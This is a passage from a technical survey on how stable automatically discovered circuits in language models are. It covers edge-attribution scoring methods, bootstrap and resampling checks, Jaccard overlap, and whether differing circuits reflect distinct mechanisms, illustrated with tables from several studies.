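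They also question an edge from eating to hunger, because people are usually hungry before they eat. This objection is weaker, because an edge describes the order of the model's computation, and a model that reads "ate" may well infer hunger from it. The order of events in the world therefore doesn't establish whether an edge is correct about the network.

Ablation gives some independent support. Yin and colleagues removed the latents in their circuits and found effects similar to those for SHIFT, a method that selects latents by intervening on them. They also found that a small set of edges, together with the latents they connect, governed the model's predictions. These results support the selection of latents more than they support any particular edge, because a circuit can include a false edge between two important latents.

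For some purposes the edges hardly matter. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies in which gender and profession were strongly linked. They used regression to find the latents that the classifier relied on, picked out the gender-related ones by hand, and set them to zero. On a test set without the link, accuracy with Pythia-70M rose from 61.9% to 90.5%, compared with 88.5% for SHIFT, and finding the latents took 37 seconds instead of 258. They could measure the effect of zeroing the latents, so an irrelevant latent on the list would have done little harm.

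The same combination could work for circuits, with regression producing a shortlist of edges and patching testing each one. This would reduce the number of interventions from an impractical billion to a manageable few hundred. The shortlist would still omit some real edges, both those that regression misses on the benchmark and any whose effect a hidden component cancels out.

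## Measuring how a circuit changes with the sample of prompts

Wang and colleagues built their circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences largely by hand. Automatic circuit discovery follows a fixed procedure, so a researcher can repeat it on a different sample of prompts and see whether the circuit is the same.

### From pairs of prompts to a subgraph

The procedure starts from pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. For the Mary-and-John task, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) used 1,000 generated sentences and corrupted each one by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". The corrupted sentence gives little basis for predicting "Mary" over "John". Researchers then score every edge on each pair, average the scores and keep the edges with the largest averages. They usually ignore the sign, so edges that work against the right answer can also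 enter the circuit.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, because each component reads from every earlier one and each attention head has three separate inputs. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1% to 2% of these edges. They worked backwards from the output, adding high-scoring edges that led into the part of the circuit already chosen. They then removed any component that lacked either incoming or outgoing edges, because it could not carry information from the prompt to the answer.

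### Exact scores and their approximations

Exact patching computes the score S(e, x, x_corr) defined earlier. It requires a separate patched run for every edge on every pair, which comes to more than 32 million runs for 1,000 pairs in GPT-2 small.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the scores of all edges on a pair from two forward passes and one backward pass:

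S ≈ (M_e(x_corr) − M_e(x)) · ∇_e Y(x)

The first factor is the change in the edge's activation. The second is the gradient, the rate at which the output measure Y changes with that activation in the clean run. EAP therefore assumes that Y changes linearly with the activation, and it is inaccurate where the relationship is curved. Suppose the logit difference rises by 1 for each unit of activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays level. If the activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the logit difference by 2. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

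On a task about documenting Python functions, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and exact ones (R² = 0.27). EAP also made the effects look about twice as large as they were.

To reduce this problem, Hanna and colleagues developed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over *m* steps between the two prompts:

S ≈ (M_e(x_corr) − M_e(x)) · (1/m) Σ ∇_e Y(x_k), for k = 1 to m

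Here x_k = x_corr + (k/m)(x − x_corr) is a blend of the two prompts' token vectors. In the example, the gradient is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, so with enough steps its average is 0.5, which gives the correct score of −4 × 0.5 = −2. Five steps were enough in the experiments, and the scores' correlation with exact ones was above 0.8 on all six tasks. On the Mary-and-John sentences, however, circuits from both approximations levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the score used the logit difference, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

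The example works out exactly only because the activation moves at a constant rate along the path. Wu and colleagues drop this assumption in conductance-based EAP (CEAP):

S ≈ Σ (M_e(x_k) − M_e(x_{k+1})) · ∇_e Y(x_k), for k = 0 to m − 1

Each gradient is now weighted by how far the activation moves during that step. They give a two-edge example where this changes the ranking. The output is the sum of the two edges' contributions, and the prompt moves from corrupted to clean in three equal steps. Edge 1's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1, so the edge contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. Edge 2's activation rises by 1 in every step with a gradient of 1/3, so it contributes 1.

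| Method | Size of score, edge 1 | Size of score, edge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2/3 | 1 |
| EAP | 5/3 × 1 = 5/3 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| EAP-IG | 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| CEAP | 2/3 | 1 |

A researcher who used EAP or EAP-IG to choose a single edge would choose the wrong one. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's underlying measure always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions, as in this example. They have no such guarantee for real networks, where components also feed into one another.

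### How a cutoff magnifies small changes

An edge is either in a circuit or out of it, so a tiny change in its score can matter as much as a large one. If a researcher scores five edges on each of two samples of prompts and keeps the three highest each time, a tiny change in one score can be enough to change which edges are kept.

| Edge | Score on sample 1 | Score on sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.98 |
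| B | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| E | 0.49 | 0.51 |

No score changes by more than 0.02, but the first circuit is A, B and C and the second is A, D and E. They share one of five edges, so their Jaccard index is 0.2. If many edges have scores near the cutoff, this will happen with samples of any practical size.

Pruning can magnify a change further, because losing one edge may disconnect others. In GPT-2 small, nearly every circuit for subject-verb agreement needs the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP scored this edge too low. When they asked for 100 or 200 edges, the selection rule left it out, and pruning then removed the entire circuit.

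Even the sign of a score can depend on the sample. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored edges with EAP-IG on 10 samples. For GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, 9.1% of edges had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others. A researcher who keeps only helpful edges would keep or reject such an edge depending on which prompts she drew.

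### One hundred resampled data sets

Méloux and colleagues have measured this instability most thoroughly. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. Their tasks were the Mary-and-John sentences, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

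They first looked at how much the scores of individual edges varied across prompts. Exact patching was computationally feasible only for GPT-2 small, on the Mary-and-John and Greater-Than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's exact score was typically about half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of these spreads, so they alone do not make a circuit unreliable. Over 1,000 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 1.6% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 3.2%. But changes of about 4% were enough to replace two of the three edges in the example above. Averaging also does not correct the error when EAP's straight-line assumption shifts an edge's score in the same direction on most prompts.

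To measure the effect on whole circuits, they drew 100 bootstrap data sets for each model and task and ran the full discovery procedure with EAP-IG on each. They also tried fresh data sets from a task generator and paraphrased versions of the prompts. The table shows the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh data sets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
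| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, Mary and John | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama Instruct, Mary and John | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

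The perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement is not very informative, because that circuit has only one edge. The means also cover different sets of tasks, since nobody paraphrased the agreement prompts. On the five combinations with all three results, the means are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh data sets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

Fresh data sets gave more stable circuits than the bootstrap did, which is surprising because two bootstrap data sets should differ from each other about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism withstands changes of wording better than individual edges withstand sampling noise. A simpler explanation would be that the original data sets were smaller than the fresh ones, but the paper does not give their sizes. The data may also have differed in other ways. For Llama on the Mary-and-John task,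 the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap experiment and on 15% in the experiment with fresh data sets.

Such high error rates also limit what we can conclude from the instability, because there is little reason to expect a procedure that fails to find a working circuit to return the same circuit twice. GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task is a better test. The bootstrap circuits there disagreed with the full model on only 11% of inputs, but their mean Jaccard index was still only 0.67.

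Both Llama models had less stable circuits than GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. This could mean circuits are harder to identify in larger models, but the study covers only two model sizes.

### Reading a Jaccard index

A Jaccard index of 0.56 sounds as if two circuits share little more than half their edges, but the overlap is larger than that. If each circuit has *n* edges and they share *s*, then

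J = s / (2n − s), so s/n = 2J / (1 + J)

For J = 0.561 this gives 0.72, so two circuits of 25 edges each would share 18 edges. Two random sets of 25 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would almost never share even one.

The Jaccard index can be low when two circuits differ in size, even if one contains the other. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for the Mary-and-John task from runs with different random seeds had a median Jaccard index of 0.53, but the larger circuit typically contained 93% of the smaller one. Reporting containment as well is helpful because circuits disagree less when one adds edges to the other than when it replaces them.

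The index also gives every edge equal weight, so a change in a circuit's core affects it as much as a change of the same size in the periphery. *CIRCUS* (2026) compares circuits across 25 combinations of analysis settings. Edges that appeared under all 25 had about 70 times the average influence of those that appeared under only one, which suggests that much of the disagreement involves weak edges. But an edge's stability correlated only modestly with the effect of ablating it (rank correlation 0.29).

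Disagreement about edges may not matter for some purposes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It resampled the examples for two behaviours and found that the edges had mean Jaccard indices of 0.58 and 0.77, while the steering vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with average cosines of 0.97 and 0.90. Each vector is an average over many latents, so replacing a few edges changes it little. The experiment used only two resamples, and it supports the stability of the steering vectors, not any claim about which edges the model uses.

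### The effect of analysis settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the analysis. They tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and replacement value, and compared each resulting circuit with the most central of the seven.

On Greater-Than, the central circuit for Llama Instruct had 28 edges. It came from EAP-IG with summed scores and average activations as replacements. Using the median score and activations from the corrupted prompt instead gave a circuit of 10 edges, which shared only three with the central circuit (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Their error rates were almost the same, at 19% and 20%. The settings mattered less on subject-verb agreement, where no circuit had an index below 0.53.

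Some of the lowest index values come from pairs in which one circuit contains the other. For the ordinary Llama model on the Mary-and-John task, one setting returned a circuit with 448 edges, while the central circuit had seven. The index was 0.016, or 7/448, which means that all seven edges were also in the larger circuit.

Across 330 runs that varied several settings and the data together, the circuits found for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than included 464 different edges in total. Of the most frequent edges listed, only four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

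Unlike the other settings, the way the researcher corrupts the prompts changes the population average μ_e. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, and found that the circuits changed with the amount of noise. A component that matters when the noise is slight may not matter when the noise makes the input unrecognisable. Two circuits found with different amounts of noise can therefore differ and both be right, because each describes the components that matter at its own noise level.

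### Steadier scores and larger samples

If noisy approximations cause part of the instability, more accurate scores should reduce it. Wu and colleagues tested this with CEAP on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, using the same three tasks. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit from each sample, and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. They did this for a range of circuit sizes, and separately for each template so that differences between templates could not add to the variance.

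CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's across these comparisons, and often more so. They also reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as EAP-IG's did, which suggests that their stability didn't come from selecting the same irrelevant edges every time. Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of consistent improvement over EAP-IG in reproducing behaviour to the test, which fixes every excluded edge at its corrupted value. The remaining activations then follow a different path from the one CEAP used for scoring.

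Circuits also become more stable with more prompts. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that in image models, agreement between repeated circuits rose steadily with the number of samples. At least some of the instability is therefore ordinary sampling variance. Researchers can estimate how much by plotting the mean Jaccard index against sample size for their own task.

### The bootstrap as a procedure

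A bootstrap requires no new prompts, so it is the easiest stability check to add to an existing study.

1. Fix the scoring method, the averaging rule, the selection rule and the circuit size.
2. From the *N* pairs of prompts, draw *N* with replacement, keeping each clean prompt with its corrupted partner. A large data set redrawn in this way contains about 63% of the original pairs, some of them several times.
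3. Average the scores over the redrawn pairs and repeat the whole selection, including pruning.
4. Do this at least 100 times.
5. Calculate the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits (4,950 pairs for 100 circuits) and report its mean and spread. Report also how much the circuits' error varies.

The scores for each pair of prompts don't change between repetitions, so a researcher who stores them needs to run the scoring method only once. For 1,000 pairs in GPT-2 small, the stored scores are about 32 million numbers, or 130 megabytes. Only the error measurements need further runs of the model.

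Reporting how often each edge appears is also useful. *Seeing Through Circuits* calls an edge stable if it appears in more than 90% of repeated circuits, borderline between 50% and 90%, and unstable below 50%. A diagram that labels edges this way lets a reader rely on the stable ones even if the circuit as a whole varies.

Méloux and colleagues propose a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means sharing 89% of their edges. They describe the threshold as tentative and want the field to discuss it. Only one of their own eight combinations of model and task would meet it, and that circuit has a single edge. The threshold is stricter for small circuits. Replacing one edge lowers the index to 0.75 in a circuit of seven edges, but only to 0.98 in a circuit of 100.

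Some researchers use the bootstrap to choose edges as well as to report on them. Nikankin and colleagues scored edges on 10 bootstrap data sets and kept those whose confidence interval lay clearly on one side of zero:

μ_e ± 1.96 · σ_e / √10

Here μ_e and σ_e are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's score over the bootstrap data sets. Since σ_e already estimates the standard error of that score, a normal bootstrap interval would use it directly. Dividing it by √10 makes the interval about a third as wide, and drawing more bootstrap data sets would narrow the interval further without adding any information about the model. The filter therefore admits more unstable edges than the 95% level suggests.

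Even so, in all six combinations of model and task in the validation tests, the filter raised a score that rewards circuits for doing the task well. It worsened a second score, which penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, in four of the six. Discarding inconsistent edges can thus leave part of the model's behaviour out of the circuit.

### What resampling cannot detect

A bootstrap only redraws the prompts that a researcher already has, so it cannot detect sampling bias. If all her sentences mention the recipient once, as in the earlier example, the circuits from her resamples may agree almost perfectly even if the model uses other edges when a sentence mentions the recipient twice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that circuits for different variants of the same task can differ greatly, with mean Jaccard indices of only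 0.30 to 0.66.

A rare kind of prompt is easier to notice than a kind that is missing from the sample. If only one of the 1,000 prompts in a sample is of an unusual kind, and it strongly affects the scores, about 37% of the bootstrap data sets will omit it, and the circuits found from them will differ from those found from the rest.

The usual bootstrap also treats prompts as independent. If 1,000 prompts come from 15 templates, redrawing individual prompts keeps each template's share of the sample nearly the same each time. Redrawing whole templates, with all their prompts, shows how much the circuit depends on the choice of templates. This usually gives a lower and more realistic estimate of the circuit's stability, though 15 templates are still few, and redrawing them can't account for templates the researcher never wrote.

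Bootstrapping also fails to reveal errors that recur in every resample, such as EAP scoring a saturated edge at zero. It can miss non-identifiability as well, because if two circuits explain the behaviour equally well but the selection rule always prefers one of them, every resample will return that one. Even when the circuits do vary, the reason may be unclear. Méloux and colleagues found that the Jaccard indices for GPT-2 small sometimes formed separate clusters. Switching between several distinct circuits would produce this pattern, but so could a few edges close to the cutoff.

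### Averages that hide opposite effects

An edge's score can keep the same sign across bootstrap data sets even when the edge has opposite effects on different prompts. Suppose that patching an edge lowers the logit difference by 1 on 700 of 1,000 prompts and raises it by 1 on the other 300. The average effect is −0.4, with a standard error of 0.03. The score will be negative in practically every bootstrap data set, so a researcher will confidently describe the edge as helping the model to answer, even though it does the opposite on 30% of the prompts.

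Average scores for a whole circuit can also hide variation between prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. For example, a circuit that recovers 190% of the logit difference on half the prompts and −10% on the other half would average 90%.

Wu and colleagues consider most of this variation harmless because the extreme percentages tend to come from prompts on which the full model's own effect is close to zero. Dividing by such a small number turns a small discrepancy into a huge percentage. This explains the extreme percentages, but it doesn't apply to edge scores like those in the example, which involve no division.

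Wu and colleagues also report a case in which a circuit found on one prompt seems to have the wrong effect on another. After "The teachers the parent", GPT-2 gave the correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than the incorrect ones. This margin was 0.07 with only the circuit found on that prompt, and −0.22 with only the circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and". They conclude that the second circuit drove the model in the opposite direction. But their test holds everything outside the circuit at its activations on the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which itself favours the incorrect forms. The second circuit may therefore have had little effect, leaving the margin close to that of the corrupted prompt, which they do not report.

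Syed and colleagues define their score by dropping the signs of the effects before averaging, which stops opposite effects from cancelling. An edge with effects of +2 and −2 then scores 2 instead of 0. But noise no longer cancels either. An edge whose effect varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1 would score about 0.8, and using more prompts would not lower the score.

A histogram of the scores for individual prompts shows whether they form one group or two, which the standard deviation alone doesn't show. The researcher can also easily report the share of prompts whose score has the opposite sign from the mean. If there are two groups, she can check whether a known property of the prompts separates them, such as whether "Mary" or "John" comes first. She should choose these properties before looking at the scores, or confirm the split on new prompts, because if she tries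 enough properties, one will separate the groups by chance.

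## Deciding whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Suppose a researcher finds one circuit on sentences that mention the recipient once and another on sentences that mention the recipient twice, and the two differ by more than resampling the prompts can explain. The model may compute the answer in two ways. Or it may compute it in one way but use more edges than it needs, and the discovery procedure happened to keep different ones each time. Pooling the sentences would have produced a single circuit whichever explanation is true. So pooling can merge several mechanisms into one circuit, and analyzing the sentences separately can split one mechanism into several.

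### Templates with almost no overlap

The strongest structural evidence for several mechanisms comes from an experiment in which Wu and colleagues compared prompts with different wording. They took 1,000 prompts from one task, written in several templates, scored the edges with CEAP and extracted a circuit for each prompt separately. They chose a circuit size at which the average error in faithfulness was below 0.2. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the circuits fell into two groups according to their templates, with many edges shared within each group and almost none shared between them. They also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the Mary-and-John and Greater-Than tasks.

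Noise in the scores for single prompts can't explain the two groups, because it would have reduced the overlap within each group too. A real difference in computation is plausible, even though people call both tasks subject-verb agreement. After "The teachers the parent", the noun that governs the verb is the last word, so the model can read its number there. After "The book on the table", some attention head has to move the number of "book" to the last position.

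Wu and colleagues suggest reversing the usual definition, so that a task is a set of prompts that use the same circuit. They also tested whether training could make a model use one circuit for every template, using transformers that other researchers had trained on code with most weights fixed at zero, which tends to produce smaller circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in models with fewer nonzero weights. But on one of the two tasks, the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose to about the same level. The sparser models may have reused the same few components for everything, so the greater overlap between templates is not good evidence that their mechanisms had merged.

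All this evidence concerns which edges the circuits contain. Apart from the one doubtful case described earlier, Wu and colleagues did not report what happens when a circuit from one group of templates is run on prompts from the other.

### One circuit from two tasks

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows how easily a standard procedure can merge different mechanisms into one circuit. The researchers deliberately mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, and looked for one circuit. The addition prompts were of the form "10 + 50 =". In entity binding, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then has to say what box D contains. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every edge corrupted.

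| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found for each task alone was nearly useless on the other task's prompts, so the two tasks rely on different edges. Yet the circuit found on the mixture did as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It was two circuits combined, which its faithfulness did not show.

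Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. Llama-3.1-8B has about a million edges, so a circuit has about 50,000, which is enough to include both mechanisms. Mixing the tasks halves the average score of an edge that matters for only one of them, but this applies equally to edges from either task, and enough of both stay above the cutoff.

### Variants of a single task

The researchers then asked whether prompts from a single task can differ in the same way. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the difficulty or the subject matter but not the rule that determines the answer. They found a circuit on 600 prompts from each variant and tested it on 200 prompts from the others. The shortfall of variant *i*'s circuit on variant *j* is

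Δ = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on prompts D. They counted a transfer as failed only if Δ was larger than the variation they found by bootstrapping the test prompts.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
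| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, every circuit worked on every variant. Entity binding circuits worked much less consistently across variants. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

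The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret because the circuit that transfers may contain everything the other needs, or the two may be separate mechanisms that share some parts.

Overlap would have been a poor substitute for these tests. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. A researcher could not have identified the kind of pair from an index of 0.5 alone.

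### Grouping prompts before finding circuits

To test variants, a researcher must guess in advance which differences matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* instead proposes grouping the prompts by how the model processes them, then running an ordinary discovery method on each group.

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. Each prompt is now a list of ones and zeros with an entry for every edge.
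3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means, which places each prompt with the group whose average is nearest.
5. Find a circuit for each group.

On a mixture of Mary-and-John and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, the method formed seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. The circuits from the four Mary-and-John groups had high faithfulness on Mary-and-John prompts and almost none on sequences, and the other three showed the reverse. When the researchers split the prompts at random, every circuit worked moderately well on both tasks. Seven groups is a lot for two tasks, though, and the method had probably split a single sequence-completion mechanism into three groups. Those groups did not correspond to the variants of the task the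 researchers had written, and the circuits for those variants had all transferred to one another.

Within a single task, the method separated the variants in all seven pairs where circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. It placed every Mary-and-John prompt, and 87% to 99% of entity-binding prompts, in a group made up mostly of one variant. In four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits each clearly covered a different variant, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random splits produced a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, grouping did not consistently do better than random splitting.

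For these tests, the researchers also set K, the number of groups, to the number of variants, because an automatic criterion produced too many groups. Someone with unlabelled prompts would not know the number of variants, so the researchers treat the groups as hypotheses to test rather than as discovered mechanisms.

### Why paraphrases gave stable circuits

These results seem to conflict with those of Méloux and colleagues, who found that circuits stayed fairly stable when they paraphrased the prompts. However, Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of that study as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically.

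Much of the conflict arises because the two groups measured different things. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits built from scores averaged over a whole data set. Suppose that edges 1 and 2 each score 1 on template A and 0 on template B, while edges 3 and 4 do the opposite. Circuits for single prompts from the two templates share no edges, so their Jaccard index is 0. But in any data set with equal numbers of both templates, all four edges average 0.5. A researcher who keeps four edges then finds the same circuit every time, and the index is 1. If each paraphrased data set mixed several wordings, averaging would have hidden the differences between the circuits for those wordings.

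The two studies also changed their prompts in different ways. Méloux and colleagues used paraphrases, which can change many words while keeping the order of the names and the number of mentions the same. Wu and colleagues used templates that changed the sentence structure. Méloux and colleagues also have no paraphrase result for subject-verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap. High stability under paraphrase therefore shows that a procedure returns a similar average circuit for reworded data, but the model could still use several mechanisms for individual prompts.

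### Two sufficient paths in one network

The opposite error is possible because a network can contain more than one sufficient path to the same answer. For example, the following network computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, *a* and *b*, along two paths.

c = ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

d = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Path *c* counts how many inputs are on and responds when the count is one. Path *d* responds to the difference between the inputs. The output is (c + d)/2, and a value above 0.25 means "yes".

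| Input (a, b) | Full network | Counting path alone | Difference path alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either of the two paths alone gives the right answer on all four proper inputs. A discovery method that deletes edges as long as the answers don't change will therefore delete whichever path it tries first and then have to keep the other. Two runs that try the paths in a different order can return circuits with no edges in common, even though the network did the same thing both times.

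Testing inputs outside the proper four does not settle which circuit is correct, because the full network matches the counting path on (0.5, 0.5) and the difference path on (0, 2). However, removing either path halves the size of the output, which shows that the network uses both.

Other ambiguities remain after any experiment on the proper inputs. The unit ReLU(a − b) is active only on (1, 0), so one researcher could say that it computes "*a* and not *b*", and another that it checks whether *a* is greater than *b*. The two descriptions are equivalent when the inputs are zeros and ones. The trained exclusive-or network described at the start was ambiguous in the same way.

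### Circuits for common and rare words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for false splits of this kind in real language models. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the same five words again. The model has to copy the target. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, because Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each word occurs in it.

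They divided words into four frequency bands, matched for length, and added a control condition that drew on all four. For each model and condition they generated three sets of prompts and found a circuit on each, which made 75 circuits. Their main method, ACDC, starts with the full network and removes an edge e from the current circuit C if

KL(p_full ‖ p_{C∖e}) < τ

Here KL measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next token have moved from the full model's, and τ is a threshold.

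Word frequency had a small, statistically reliable effect on which edges ACDC selected, but repeating the extraction had a far larger one. The models had seemed to treat rare and common words differently because circuits for rare words were consistently larger in the four larger models, and circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of only 0.37 in the largest model. But two circuits from the same band had an index of only 0.39.

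To test whether the differing edges had different functions, Bayat Makou and colleagues defined a universal core, the edges found in all five conditions. They then added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
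| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

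In every model, the gain from adding a band's edges to the core, measured on that same band, equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. This suggests that the added edges included everything in that band's circuit outside the core, not just the edges unique to the band. If so, the comparison amounts to running each complete circuit on the other bands, which is still a good test of whether the circuits differ in function.

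The universal core, meaning the edges found in all five conditions, kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Requiring all five is too strict when ACDC can keep either of two equivalent edges, because if it keeps a different one in just one condition, both are excluded from the core. Including edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models.

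### How small a difference the tests could find

A failure to find separate mechanisms means little if the tests could not have found them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a case known to have two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that open with one of two cue words. After one cue, the model has to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it has to ignore the prompt and give an answer memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged copying but not memory, while removing MLP blocks damaged memory but not copying.

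On those six models, the same procedure clearly separated the circuits by rule. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, and circuits for different rules had one of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 that their sizes alone would produce. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that use different kinds of component, but it is less certain that it could distinguish two that share most of their parts.

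The transfer test also had limited statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band. It could easily have missed a smaller advantage.

The test found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their way of ablating edges, because it vanished when they set the excluded edges to zero. But zeroing reduced the three largest models to almost no accuracy, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was no longer significant, but in those three models it was larger than before, at 5 to 7 points. The evidence against a large division of labour between rare and common words is stronger than the evidence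 against a small one.

Transfer was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones, probably because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. When the team repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The main result still held there, as the edges produced 94% to 99% as much gain on other bands as on their own band.

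In a separate experiment that did not depend on circuits, the team ran the model on a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model now produced the second prompt's target. At the best layer it did so at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. However, the best layer was usually close to the output, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the model has mostly finished copying. The swap therefore shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence about how the model arrived at the answer.

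The one real difference was that the final answer emerged later in the network for rare words. When the researchers converted the residual stream at each layer into a prediction, the answer emerged about 61% to 72% of the way through for common words and 78% to 90% for rare ones. The cause is unknown. A model can evidently take more layers to reach an answer on some inputs without using a separate circuit for them.

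### Keeping edges or keeping components

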